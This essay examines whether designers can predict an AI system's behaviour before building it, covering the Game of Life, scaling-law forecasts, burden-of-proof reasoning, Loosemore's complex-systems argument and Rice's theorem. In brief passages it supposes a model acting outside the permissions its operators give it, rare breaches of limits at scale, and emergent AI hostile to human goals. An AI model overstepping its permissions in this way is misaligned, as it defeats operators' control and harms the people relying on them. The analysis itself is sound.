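# Can designers predict what an AI system will do before they build it, and who has to prove it?

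## What it means to predict an AI system before building it

People who build and study AI systems disagree about how much anyone can know about a system's behaviour before it exists. One side says designers can work out, forecast or at least bound what the whole system will do by studying its design. The other says they can only find out by building, testing and tuning it.

In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a set of posts to a mailing list about advanced AI, Loosemore (2006) warned designers that they could not be certain what they would get "until they actually build a complete working version". In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set the field nearly the opposite goal of choosing the properties a system should have, then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. They think the field is far from reaching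 it.

### Local mechanisms and global behaviour

A local mechanism is a rule that governs one part of a system and its interactions with other parts. Global behaviour is what the whole system does, including how well it performs, what abilities it has and which limits it keeps to. The Game of Life, devised by the British mathematician John Conway in the late 1960s and made public in 1970, shows how little a system's global behaviour can resemble its local mechanisms.

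The game runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step all the cells change at once, by these rules:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

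Now take five live cells (marked #) and apply the rules four times.

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

The original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. If nothing gets in its way it will cross the grid like this for ever. Players call it a glider. No rule is about movement, and no cell moves; cells only switch on and off where they are. Richard Guy, a member of Conway's group, found the glider in 1969 while the group was following the fate of a different pattern by hand. (Loosemore later took the game as evidence for his side of the dispute.)

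Gliders are a stock example of emergence, in which a whole behaves in ways that its parts do not alone. The word also has several other meanings. The philosopher David Chalmers considered six definitions in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a post to an internet discussion group. He thought "a property that none of the parts has" was far too common to be interesting, since a deck of cards has many such properties. He preferred to define emergence as complexity that results from combining simple parts in simple ways, or as a system having interesting properties outside its designer's goals. Language model research mostly uses a narrower definition, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), under which an ability is emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small ones.

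That definition makes surprise part of what "emergent" means. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to this and instead call a system emergent when a new, shorter description of the whole predicts its behavior well enough that people can stop tracking the parts. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how a fluid will flow without tracking its molecules. The glider also meets their definition, because people can predict that after 1,000 steps it will be 250 cells down and 250 to the right without working through the cells. It is emergent and now perfectly predictable, even though it surprised the people who found it. Calling an AI system's ability emergent therefore leaves open whether anyone predicted it or could have.

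In a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, the local mechanisms are about as simple as those in Conway's Game of Life. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. The architecture is the system's parts and how they connect, as distinct from what the system learns.

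The comparison with the Game of Life starts to mislead here, because Conway's cells all follow the same fixed rules, while training sets every weight individually from an enormous body of text. Krakauer and colleagues call the learning case "knowledge-in" emergence, because the structure comes from a complex environment. They contrast it with the "knowledge-out" emergence of physics, where the structure comes from many simple parts. A designer can specify the entire architecture in advance, but the weights do not exist until training has run. Predicting global behaviour from the design therefore also requires predicting how the data will shape the weights.

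### Deriving, extrapolating, simulating, building

Some facts about a system can be deduced from its rules without running it. In the Game of Life, for example, influence cannot spread faster than one cell per step, whatever the pattern, because each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours.

Neural networks ought to suit this method well. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that they consist only of mathematics and code, so there is no gap between object and equations like the one physicists face. In practice, they are hard to analyze because they combine millions or trillions of weights with deeply nested nonlinear functions and messy data. Theorists have had some successes, such as using networks of infinite width, where the mathematics is simpler, to predict how the best size of training step should change as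 a model grows. But Nguyen concludes that results in AI typically come from experiments and only rarely confirm an earlier prediction.

Extrapolation requires less understanding. Researchers build small versions of a system, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the size they care about. Biderman and colleagues remark that one can do this without knowing what drives the property in question. That is convenient, but it is also the method's weakness, because a fitted curve doesn't show where it stops holding. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, small starting patterns tend to settle down quickly, but one with just five cells, the R-pentomino, takes 1,103 steps.

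Simulation means running a model of the system in place of the system. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, defended it as a source of real knowledge. According to CogSci Summaries, he argued that a simulation makes explicit what people could otherwise derive only with great effort. But an exact simulation of the Game of Life is the Game of Life, and an exact simulation of a training run takes as much computation as the run. Simulation therefore gives advance knowledge only when a model that needs less computation keeps the features that matter. For some processes, called computationally irreducible, no method is much faster than running the process itself.

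The remaining option is to build the system and watch what it does. Matuschak, in notes on *The Sciences of the Artificial*, quotes Simon's example of time-sharing systems, early computers that served many users at once. Designers had only fragments of theory, most of their performance predictions were badly wrong, and most of the first designs had serious faults. They therefore improved the systems mainly by building them and observing what happened.

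Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell made this a general doctrine in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*: "Each new machine that is built is an experiment" (Newell and Simon, 1975). They meant informed experiments rather than blind trial and error, since a program's makers can look inside it. A few runs and a look at the code may be enough to expose the flaw in a theorem-proving program, for example, without gathering statistics from a hundred copies. This part of the doctrine has aged less well than the rest, because anyone with access to a trained network can read every weight and still not understand much about it.

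Real projects mix these methods. For example, a lab might build and test a small prototype, then extrapolate from the results to forecast what a larger model will do.

### Average performance, particular abilities and bounds

How well any of this works depends heavily on what one wants to predict.

Average performance is the easiest thing to predict. For language models, the usual measure is loss, the average error in predicting each next piece of text. According to Biderman and colleagues, labs now routinely use a model's size and computing budget to predict its final loss with reasonable accuracy. The labs use the forecast to plan a training run and to notice when one is going wrong.

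A particular ability is harder to predict than loss, because it can improve greatly while the loss barely changes. Loss is roughly the average, over all the words in a test text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Suppose that one word in ten thousand is the answer to a sum, and that a model which used to give each such answer a probability of one in a thousand now gives it a probability near one. The model has gone from very poor to excellent at sums. Its loss on those words has dropped by about 7, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.0007, which is too little to see on the loss curve.

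Designers cannot assume that a forecast of a model's average loss also predicts what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Even when performance improved predictably, the choice of text for measuring loss could matter. For one pair of training datasets, changing that text reversed which dataset appeared to give the better model. The 39% figure describes one collection of models and tasks and may not hold for others, since the same task sometimes scaled predictably in one laboratory's setup but not in another's.

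*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports the idea that averaging errors is part of the problem. Its method, which feeds a second neural network the errors on individual pieces of text, predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than standard curves fitted to average loss.

One result does help the forecasters somewhat. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. If that is right, loss does determine abilities in a sense, but nobody knows which abilities those are until somebody trains a model to that loss and tests it.

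The third target is a bound, a limit that the system's behaviour never crosses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines a system as weakly predictable in a new environment if an observer can name at least one decision it is guaranteed not to take there, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Past behaviour may not be enough to establish even weak predictability, because two systems with different internal models of the world can act identically in the environment where people observed them and differently in a new one.

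Averages and test scores are little help in establishing that a system will stay within a limit. If a system breaks a limit once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 cases will miss this about 99 times out of 100, but a service with a hundred million uses a day will have around a hundred breaches daily. Researchers can sometimes estimate such rates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes extrapolations of harmful behaviour to as much as a thousand times more queries. Such forecasts of how often a system will break a limit are useful, but they don't guarantee that the limit will hold.

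Bounds also give little help in predicting abilities. We can't infer from the speed limit in the Game of Life that gliders exist. A program that prints nothing satisfies any limit on what it may print, so satisfying such a limit doesn't show that a program can do anything useful.

### What "before" can mean

It is fairly clear when construction of a bridge starts, but a trained model is built in stages. People who claim to have predicted what a model would do "before building it" may therefore have made their predictions at quite different stages.

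The earliest time to predict a system's behavior is before any code exists, which is the stage Loosemore had in mind. The designer then has a description of the parts, knowledge of earlier systems, and whatever conclusions they can draw from these by argument or educated guess.

Designers can also forecast later, from small prototypes, but by then they have done a good deal of building. Lourie and colleagues fitted their forecasts to models of 4 to 34 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which is tiny by current standards. The smallest train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, but getting an accurate curve took 256 combinations of training settings at each size. With only 4 combinations, there was no visible curve to extend. They also report that most of the cost of developing a model now comes from experiments rather than the final training run. Someone who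 forecasts at this stage may therefore already have trained hundreds of systems and spent much of the money. Loosemore was attacking confidence in a design on paper, so his warning gives little reason to doubt forecasts from prototypes, and their success does not refute him.

Later still, the forecast may come before the full training run begins, or only before it ends. Biderman and colleagues want predictions "before the run finishes and ideally before it begins". Waiting until the run is under way can make a forecast more accurate. They cite evidence that snapshots from partway through a run predict how much of its training text a model will memorise better than smaller models trained to the end do. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports an attempt to forecast when an ability would arrive during training, using 466 runs of small models that learn certain tasks abruptly. Warnings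 based on a single signal failed, because the signal could look the same in runs where the ability never arrived. Error margins fitted under one set of training conditions did not hold under another.

The last point at which designers can make a prediction is after the main training run but before the model is assembled into a product. The model still has to go through post-training, further training that teaches it to follow instructions and to favour the answers people prefer. It then gets a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training alone can substantially shift performance on tasks without any change to the computing budget of the main run. A forecast that is correct for the bare model can therefore be wrong for the product.

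### Burdens of proof

Designers usually have incomplete knowledge of what an AI system will do before they build it, so the dispute is partly about who has to supply the evidence. A burden of proof has four parts: the claim, the party who must support it, the standard of evidence, and the default, which is the outcome if the evidence falls short.

Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, explain the burden of proof with an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B is against it. M will invest only if convinced that the property is profitable. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money and B wins, even if B has said nothing. Wigmore called A's burden the "risk of nonpersuasion". How heavy it is depends on the standard of proof, which in court ranges from a scintilla of evidence to proof beyond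 reasonable doubt. Walton and Macagno also distinguish the overall burden, which stays on the same side throughout the dispute, from smaller burdens that shift between the sides as they argue. B may have to answer A's expert witness but never has to prove that the property is a bad investment.

A developer in A's place might claim that a planned model will never act outside the permissions its operators give it. If the developer must support this claim with tests on prototypes, the training run does not start if the tests fall short. If critics must instead show that the model will overstep, the run goes ahead if they cannot. The facts about the model are the same in both cases, so when neither side can produce much evidence before the run, whether it starts depends on who has the burden of proof.

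## The argument that intelligence cannot be derived from a design on paper

Richard Loosemore, who wrote about both AI and cognitive psychology, warned that the usual methods might never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could cope with the whole human world instead of one kind of problem such as planning. He called this the complex systems problem and argued the case from 2005 to 2008 on two mailing lists, on a blog and in a workshop paper.

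Loosemore thought AGI was possible and expected other approaches to succeed where the usual ones failed. People can produce things without being able to derive them, as dog breeders did long before anyone had heard of genetics. Landgrebe and Smith, by contrast, argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is impossible, because human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that works inside a computer.

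### The steps of the argument

Loosemore's argument grew out of a quarrel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who favoured designs built around Bayesian inference, the mathematical rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) described systems built from many simple, roughly identical elements that exchange messages and adapt. The result is usually chaos. Sometimes the system locks into one state soon after starting, and occasionally it settles into orderly behaviour that nobody can derive from the rules of the elements. Only systems of this last kind are "complex" in his sense. In a 2007 workshop paper, *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, he called this gap between the elements' rules and the system's behaviour the global-local disconnect.

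Put together from these and his later writings, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some systems of many interacting parts have regular global behaviour that nobody can derive from their local mechanisms. (Empirical, with a conjecture attached that no mathematics will ever do it.)
2. Systems whose parts interact in tangled, nonlinear ways usually turn out like this. (Empirical.)
3. An AGI will need parts that interact in such ways, because it has to form its own concepts from experience of a real environment. (Empirical, but about machines nobody had built.)
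4. So an AGI will probably be a complex system, at least in part. (An inference from the steps above.)
5. In a complex system, the mechanisms behind a behaviour may look nothing like the behaviour. Designers therefore can't work back from what they want, and may not get there by improving a design that half works. (Empirical, and the step with the least evidence behind it.)
6. The danger is serious enough that researchers should assume the worst and change their method. (A judgement about risk.)

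Loosemore called this a risk. He thought the signs that AGI would be complex were overwhelming, but he allowed that it might not be. He added that nobody could ever work out the exact odds, so researchers would have to choose without knowing them.

His evidence for the first step was Conway's Game of Life. He said that no set of equations will ever derive all the game's regular forms, such as gliders, from its rules. That is too strong, because a program could run every small pattern in turn and print the ones that return to their starting shape, including gliders. Nobody has a way to get the list without running the patterns, but people who build things in the game don't need the whole list. Once players knew how gliders behave, they designed computers made out of them, and the computers worked. An engineer needs to predict only the behaviours that a design relies on, not everything the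 rules can produce.

Loosemore objected that the designers of the Bayesian systems started from what the whole system ought to do, which was to reason well about probabilities, and then assumed that the parts should do the same on a small scale. He compared this to laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where each tile seems to fit its neighbours and the mismatch appears only when the floor gets large. A Bayesian system with a few tidy pieces of knowledge supplied by its programmer might run well for a while and then gradually stop working.

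A day later Loosemore made the point through an imaginary complexity theorist, who says that whenever people add strongly adaptive mechanisms to a system, it becomes chaotic, dead or complex. The theorist adds that the global behaviour of a complex system looks very different from its local mechanisms, so an AGI that was Bayesian at both levels would be an anomaly. Loosemore also compared the Bayesians to Ptolemy's astronomers, who could match any observed orbit by adding more circles to their model and so never had to ask whether planets move that way.

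Yudkowsky had two answers. He said that he used Bayesian inference to measure how well a mind works, much as an engineer measures lift, which helps in building an aeroplane but isn't enough to build one. He also argued that if planets moved in ellipses that took too much computation to calculate exactly, knowing about the ellipses would still help astronomers choose better approximations. I think that is a fair defence of having an ideal to aim at.

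 It leaves open whether an approximation that somebody can actually build will keep the ideal's good behaviour, and that was the thing Loosemore doubted.

### Four features that defeat design

Critics asked which mechanisms make a system complex, and in April 2008 Loosemore listed four features on his blog.

- **Memory.** What a part does now depends on stored information about the past.
- **Development.** The part changes its character over time.
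- **Identity.** The result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, as well as on their types.
- **Nonlinearity.** Effects are out of proportion to their causes and don't simply add up.

Each of these four features rules out a shortcut of the kind physicists use to study a gas. Gas molecules keep no record of earlier collisions, they don't change with age, and one molecule of oxygen is interchangeable with another, so physicists can ignore the individuals and work with averages such as temperature and pressure. If a system has memory, a snapshot of its present state is not enough to predict its behaviour. If it develops, the rules measured last week may be out of date. Averaging no longer works when the parts have distinct identities, and nonlinearity prevents anyone from analysing the parts separately and adding up the results.

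Loosemore wrote that nobody understands any system in physics or engineering whose components interact in all four ways. He added that no engineer had even tried to make such a system behave in a way chosen beforehand.

Loosemore's own favourite example, Conway's Game of Life, has only one of the features on his list, nonlinearity (three live neighbours bring a dead cell to life, but six do not). Its cells have no memory beyond their current state, never develop, and are interchangeable. So a system can be complex without most of the features. Loosemore admitted elsewhere that no fixed set of features always produces complexity, and that he was reporting a pattern people had observed, which makes his list a rule of thumb.

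Ed Porter, a member of the AGI mailing list, thought the claim was false even as a rule of thumb. He was sure that many AI programs had all four features and worked more or less as planned, with a little experimentation along the way, though he couldn't name one offhand. Loosemore replied that he had never said narrow AI, built for limited tasks, could not work, only that nobody could extend such systems into AGI. He said their makers had been "mollycoddling" them by keeping the runs short, limiting the environments, and supplying the meanings of the symbols instead of leaving that to the systems. He argued that a full AGI left on its own for a lifetime would show the effects of complexity that this treatment had hidden.

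Porter then offered Google as a counterexample. Its systems stored huge amounts of information, adapted their indexes, distinguished individual users and made many nonlinear decisions, for instance in handling word forms. They had run for about a decade and remained remarkably stable. He also pointed out that the blog's original claim covered any engineering system, with no exemption for small or narrow ones, and that the revised claim included no way to estimate how large a system has to be, or how much of each feature it needs, before design fails.

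Google is a good counterexample to the blog's claim. It is a weaker one to the idea that such systems are hard to derive, because a company can steer a system by testing and correcting it without working out its behaviour on paper. Porter's remark about experimentation allowed for that. But Porter was right to complain about the missing threshold, because after the revision no working system short of a full AGI could count against Loosemore's claim.

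### The concept-builders and the missing 1%

Loosemore used an invented example to show how a sensible project could go wrong. In it, evolution is improving simple nervous systems when it arrives at units he called concept-builders. Each unit competes constantly with the others, and most are inactive at any time. Some produce offspring, and some lock onto a small cluster of other units and follow whatever those do.

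An outside observer would see something much tidier. The units would seem to stand for concepts such as *chair*, *upside-down* and *desperation*. When two of them had offspring, the system would seem to have combined two old concepts into a new one. An engineer might reasonably leave out the fighting as noise and build a clean version, in which each unit has a precise meaning and new concepts form by clear rules.

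In the example, the fighting makes the system work. Loosemore compared it to an ecology, in which species stay in balance without cooperating. He didn't think the real case had to be that extreme. The system might be 99% understandable, with the other 1% being mechanism that has no apparent purpose. For example, a few parameters might mean nothing at the level of concepts, yet the intelligence would collapse without them.

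Loosemore argued that designers may not be able to fix a clean design by building it, seeing what it lacks and adding that. There may be no relationship between what the missing mechanism has to do and what it looks like, so they would have to search through all possible mechanisms. There might also be no mechanism that would make this particular design work.

Suppose the missing part involves 100 yes-or-no choices. If each correct choice makes the system slightly better, a builder can settle them one at a time in about 100 tests. If nothing improves until all 100 are right, the builder may need up to 2¹⁰⁰ tests, or about 10³⁰. Loosemore's argument holds only if building intelligence is close to the second case. His example describes such a case, but an invented example can't show that intelligence is like that.

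He saw three options for a builder:

- Build the clean version and hope. This was what many AI researchers were doing, and if he was right about intelligence it would never work.
- Build the clean version, then search for the odd mechanisms it lacks. This could conceivably work, but it might take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took. Even a billionth of that effort would be too much.
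- Copy the human cognitive system as closely as possible, since evolution has already done the searching, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters.

He chose to copy, but a builder who can't see what the odd 1% is for may not know it is there to copy. Adjusting parameters will close the gap only if designs close to the human one work nearly as well, and the example gives no reason to expect that.

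John Rose, who read the example on the list, suggested that the brain's complexity partly reflects the messy natural world it evolved in. He asked whether other kinds of intelligence would share that complexity, or whether theirs would depend on the environment they came from. If much of the complexity comes from the environment, a builder might get the odd mechanisms by exposing a system to the right environment, without copying a brain.

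Wilson (2005), in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, had already accepted that the brain is a complex system. He thought people could build an AI through emergence with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but considered this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. He wanted a design that kept the system's goals within fixed limits. He also thought complexity theory had produced much publicity and very few useful predictions.

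### Can the system tune itself?

Loosemore placed Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AGI design called Novamente, among the builders who would have to search for the missing mechanisms. Goertzel accepted more of the argument than most. He agreed that AGI systems contain a lot of complexity and that people probably couldn't set all the parameters from outside, but he thought a properly built system could set its own.

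A component that tunes a complex one presumably has to be complex too, so something must tune it in turn. Goertzel answered that a tuner can be slightly less complex than the thing it tunes, so a chain of tuners would get simpler at each link until people could manage the last one by hand. He conceded that this doesn't hold for every complex system, that he had no formal definition of complexity, and that Novamente was not literally such a chain. He also observed that Loosemore was relying on intuition as much as he was.

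Loosemore answered with two imaginary designs. The first stores a number with each statement to show how true it is, so that "I like cats" might carry the value 0.9. The second stores no such numbers. Its symbols hold material that nobody can interpret, and a truth value appears only when the system applies an operation to a group of connected symbols. If the first design fails when the system gets large and only the second works, adjusting the first design's numbers will not turn it into the second, so someone has to notice that the architecture is wrong and replace it.

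Ratcliff was not persuaded that the designs were so different. The 0.9 might itself be a temporary result, calculated from facts such as the owner having said that they like cats and their liking for a particular cat called Rosemary. If the system then learned that its owner disliked another cat, Ganji, both designs would have to update and would need tuning. He added that nobody had yet shown whether symbol systems or neural networks could grow to the size an AGI needs.

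Loosemore is right that tuning can't repair every architecture. A straight line will never fit a circle, whatever its slope. Builders will run into this problem more often the more their architecture specifies in advance. If it sets the meaning of every symbol, for example, tuning can't correct a mistake in those meanings. But tuning an architecture that specifies very little can do much of what Loosemore thought only a redesign could do.

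### Hard to compute, or hard to design?

A blogger who reviewed the 2007 paper in March 2008 agreed that intelligence involves complexity but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. A program that makes plans has to search a great many possibilities, and if its designer could tell from the rules which plan it would choose, nobody would need the program. The designer may still understand why the search finds good plans. On this view, being unable to predict an output is an ordinary result of building something useful by logical methods, and no reason to give those methods up.

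The blogger conceded part of Loosemore's argument. Hard problems force designers to approximate, and a good approximation seldom follows from the statement of the problem. General intelligence would need approximations everywhere, so designers might have to rely on experiment there. A commenter was less sympathetic, replying that programmers have known since Turing that they can't prove everything about programs in general, and they write working software anyway.

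Loosemore replied that the blogger had drifted from his main point. He meant that some early design decisions might put builders in a part of the design space from which no path leads to human-level intelligence, without their realizing it, not that some algorithms are hard to verify. The builders would keep making small improvements and would blame each disappointment on the problem being harder than they had thought.

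Because of this distinction, a chess program whose next move surprises its programmer isn't evidence for Loosemore's argument. The programmer designed it to play well, and it does. Loosemore needs cases where a design that seemed sound produces the wrong kind of behaviour overall, and where improving that design further doesn't help.

### Testing many systems instead of perfecting one

In the 2007 paper, Loosemore proposed that AI researchers work more experimentally, by systematically varying the local mechanisms that might underlie intelligence and recording how the behaviour of the whole system changed. He called this "theoretical psychology". Newell and Simon had already described each new machine as an experiment, but Loosemore wanted researchers to study large families of machines to learn how mechanisms relate to behaviour, instead of spending years on one design. He claimed that the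 few similar attempts had quickly produced impressive results.

In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore (2013) applied the idea to the study of the human mind, which he now described as almost certainly a *partial* complex system. Psychologists usually look for the best model of each ability separately. The best model of how people recognise faces might assume one kind of memory, and the best model of how they recognise words another. Each might fit its own data very well, yet no amount of refinement would join them into one theory of the mind.

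He therefore proposed that researchers work with "generators", each of which produces a large set of models as its parameters vary. A framework, a rough prototype of a theory of the whole mind, would organise the generators, and researchers would look for combinations of models that satisfy one another's constraints. The second-best model for faces might be chosen because it fits with everything else. His own framework was a generalised form of connectionism, which explains thought through networks of simple units. He thought the programme would need a new class of software tools.

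Testing at random would bring back the endless catalogue, so Loosemore used human cognition to narrow the search to a small region where at least one design is known to work. He also divided his design decisions into a framework, which he kept as simple as possible, and an implementation, which he committed to as late as he could. This is good practice whether or not intelligence is complex, because a late commitment is easier to undo.

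### Fifty years of failure

Loosemore thought the history of AI supported his argument. If the complex systems problem were real, researchers would start new approaches and abandon them when they stalled. They would make progress in particular areas but never manage to join the pieces. He said this had been happening for fifty years.

But other explanations would account for the same history. Computers may have been too slow, data too scarce, or the problem very hard. A record of failure favours one explanation over another only if failure was more likely under that explanation. If failure up to 2008 had a probability of 95% if Loosemore was right and 90% if computers were too slow, someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should end up at odds of 95 to 90, which is still close to even.

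Loosemore came close to saying this himself. He warned that if he was right, nobody would ever find clear evidence of it, because researchers could always tell themselves that they had not yet done enough work. But if researchers can't tell whether he is right or they just need to do more work, fifty years of research can't show which is true.

Events since then better support the explanation based on computing power and data. The basic method for training today's networks became well known after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a paper on it in 1986, which Loosemore's manifesto cites. For more than twenty years the method produced useful but narrow systems. Then researchers applied it to far larger networks with far more data, improved the architectures, and got systems with a much wider range of abilities. Loosemore's diagnosis better fits the approach he criticised most, in which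 programmers define the symbols and the rules for handling them, because those systems did stay narrow.

### What trained networks do to the argument

Today's large language models write programs, translate, solve mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject. This broad ability came from the sort of gradual improvement that Loosemore expected to fail, so he was wrong about that step of his argument. But nobody derived these abilities from a design. Researchers got them by training systems and testing the results, which supports his claim that intelligence can't be derived on paper.

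The networks have all four of Loosemore's features while they are in training. Their weights carry the effects of earlier text (memory) and keep changing (development). Each weight has its own value, so it matters which units are connected (identity), and the units are nonlinear. Loosemore's statement that nobody understands such systems has held up fairly well, since researchers can explain only part of what goes on inside a large network. His suggestion that engineers don't try to make them conform to a chosen behaviour has not held up, because developers choose a global target, such as low loss or obedience to instructions, and come reasonably close to it.

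They can do this because training gets round the catalogue of mechanisms. For each weight, the training procedure calculates a slope *g*, which is how fast the network's total error *L* would rise if that weight increased a little. It then moves every weight a small distance against its slope. If the step size is η, the error changes by about

ΔL ≈ −η(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

which is negative unless every slope is zero. So a mechanism doesn't have to be complete before it earns any credit. In terms of the 100 choices, training usually behaves more like the case in which each correct choice helps a little. Nobody needs to know what the finished mechanism will look like, and the fact that it bears no resemblance to its purpose does no harm.

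The formula links local parts to global performance analytically, but only for small steps and for the error that training measures. A designer can't use it to predict what abilities the network will have after a million steps, so the larger disconnect that Loosemore described remains.

Goertzel's view also holds up well, in one respect better than he expected. The system tunes itself, and the tuner is a short procedure that people can write down in full, not something only slightly simpler than what it tunes. Loosemore can reply that people still choose the architecture, largely by trial. He can also point out that a language model is quite like one of his two imaginary designs, the one he thought might still work at full size. The model has a mass of numbers that are hard to interpret, rather than a list of statements with a truth value beside each one, and it produces an estimate of how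 likely a statement is only when someone applies the right operation to those numbers. Ratcliff had guessed at the time that Loosemore meant something like a neural network.

His advice to stay close to human cognition has fared worse. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but their architecture does not closely copy the human cognitive system. Rose's question suggests a possible explanation. Much of the odd machinery that intelligence needs may come from the material a system learns from, in which case designers don't have to find it in the brain or invent it.

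All this refutes the prediction that ordinary methods will never reach AGI only if present systems count as AGI. Loosemore required a machine that learns on its own through a whole lifetime. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before releasing it, which stops most of its development, and he could call that mollycoddling too. A system that kept changing its own weights through years of unsupervised work would be a fairer test of what he said to Porter. If it stayed capable and stable, that would largely refute the claim that complexity takes over once a system is on its own.

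## When running a system is the only way to know what it does

Loosemore gave examples of systems whose behavior nobody could derive from their rules, but he had no proof that deriving it is impossible. One of his critics had brought up proofs from computer science that some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method.

### No single method works for every program

The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists.

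If somebody wrote a checker that was always right about whether a program would stop, someone else could build it into a new program called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if it got its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of the checker's answer. The checker is wrong about Contrary, so no checker can always be right.

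In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything else a program might do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "attack". To find out whether some program Q stops, one could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

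Therefore, nobody can write a checker that correctly determines, for every possible AI program, whether it will misbehave. But designers choose what to build, and they can prove a great deal about some programs. For example, they can prove that a program that counts down from ten to zero will stop. The theorem also allows checkers that sometimes return "don't know", and these can be useful.

Even a short program can be hard to predict. One program, a few lines long, starts with a positive whole number. It halves the number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Mathematicians have spent decades trying to determine whether it stops for every starting number, without success.

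A language model performs a fixed number of operations to produce each piece of text, so each of those computations stops. Proofs about what the text will be are hard to find because the model is so large, and Turing's result has little to do with the difficulty. Any real computer also has limited memory, so a program that runs on it without outside input or randomness must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. Somebody could in principle find out which by waiting, but 300 bits of memory already allow about 10⁹⁰ states. The amount of computation required is usually the practical obstacle for designers.

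### Rule 90 has a shortcut and Rule 30 may not

A designer who only wants to know what a system will do in its first million steps can find out by running it for that many steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out.

Wolfram's main examples were elementary cellular automata, which are simpler than Conway's Game of Life. The cells form a single row, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of live and dead, and a rule sets the next state for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

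In Rule 90, a cell will be live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Rule 30 is slightly more complicated. If a cell's left neighbour is dead, the cell will be live if it or its right neighbour is live now. If the left neighbour is live, the cell will be live only if it and its right neighbour are both dead now. Here are both rules, starting from one live cell:

```
              Rule 90                Rule 30
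step 0   . . . . # . . . .     . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # . # . . .     . . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # . . . # . .     . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # . # . # . # .     . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # . . . . . . . #     # # . . # . . . #
```

Anyone can write down step 4 of Rule 90 without working through steps 1 to 3. Call the position of the starting cell 0 and count cells to the right as positive. After t steps, the state of the cell at position x is

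C(t, (t + x)/2) modulo 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and "modulo 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. A remainder of 1 means live and 0 means dead. (The formula applies to cells between −t and t for which t + x is even. All the others are dead.) At step 4, the positions −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 give 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Only the two at the ends are odd, so only those two cells are live.

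The formula works because Rule 90 amounts to adding a cell's two neighbours and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. Adding neighbours also produces each row of Pascal's triangle from the row above, and the numbers in that triangle are the C(n, k).

Running Rule 90 for a million steps takes about 10¹² cell updates. The formula doesn't even require calculating the enormous number C(t, k), which is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. A million has only 20 binary digits, and seven of them are 1s, so exactly 2⁷ = 128 cells are live at step 1,000,000.

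Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. With Rule 90, one can work out the pattern from each starting cell separately and add the patterns modulo 2. This fails for Rule 30, because its result depends partly on whether the cell or its right neighbour is live, and two live cells there have the same effect as one.

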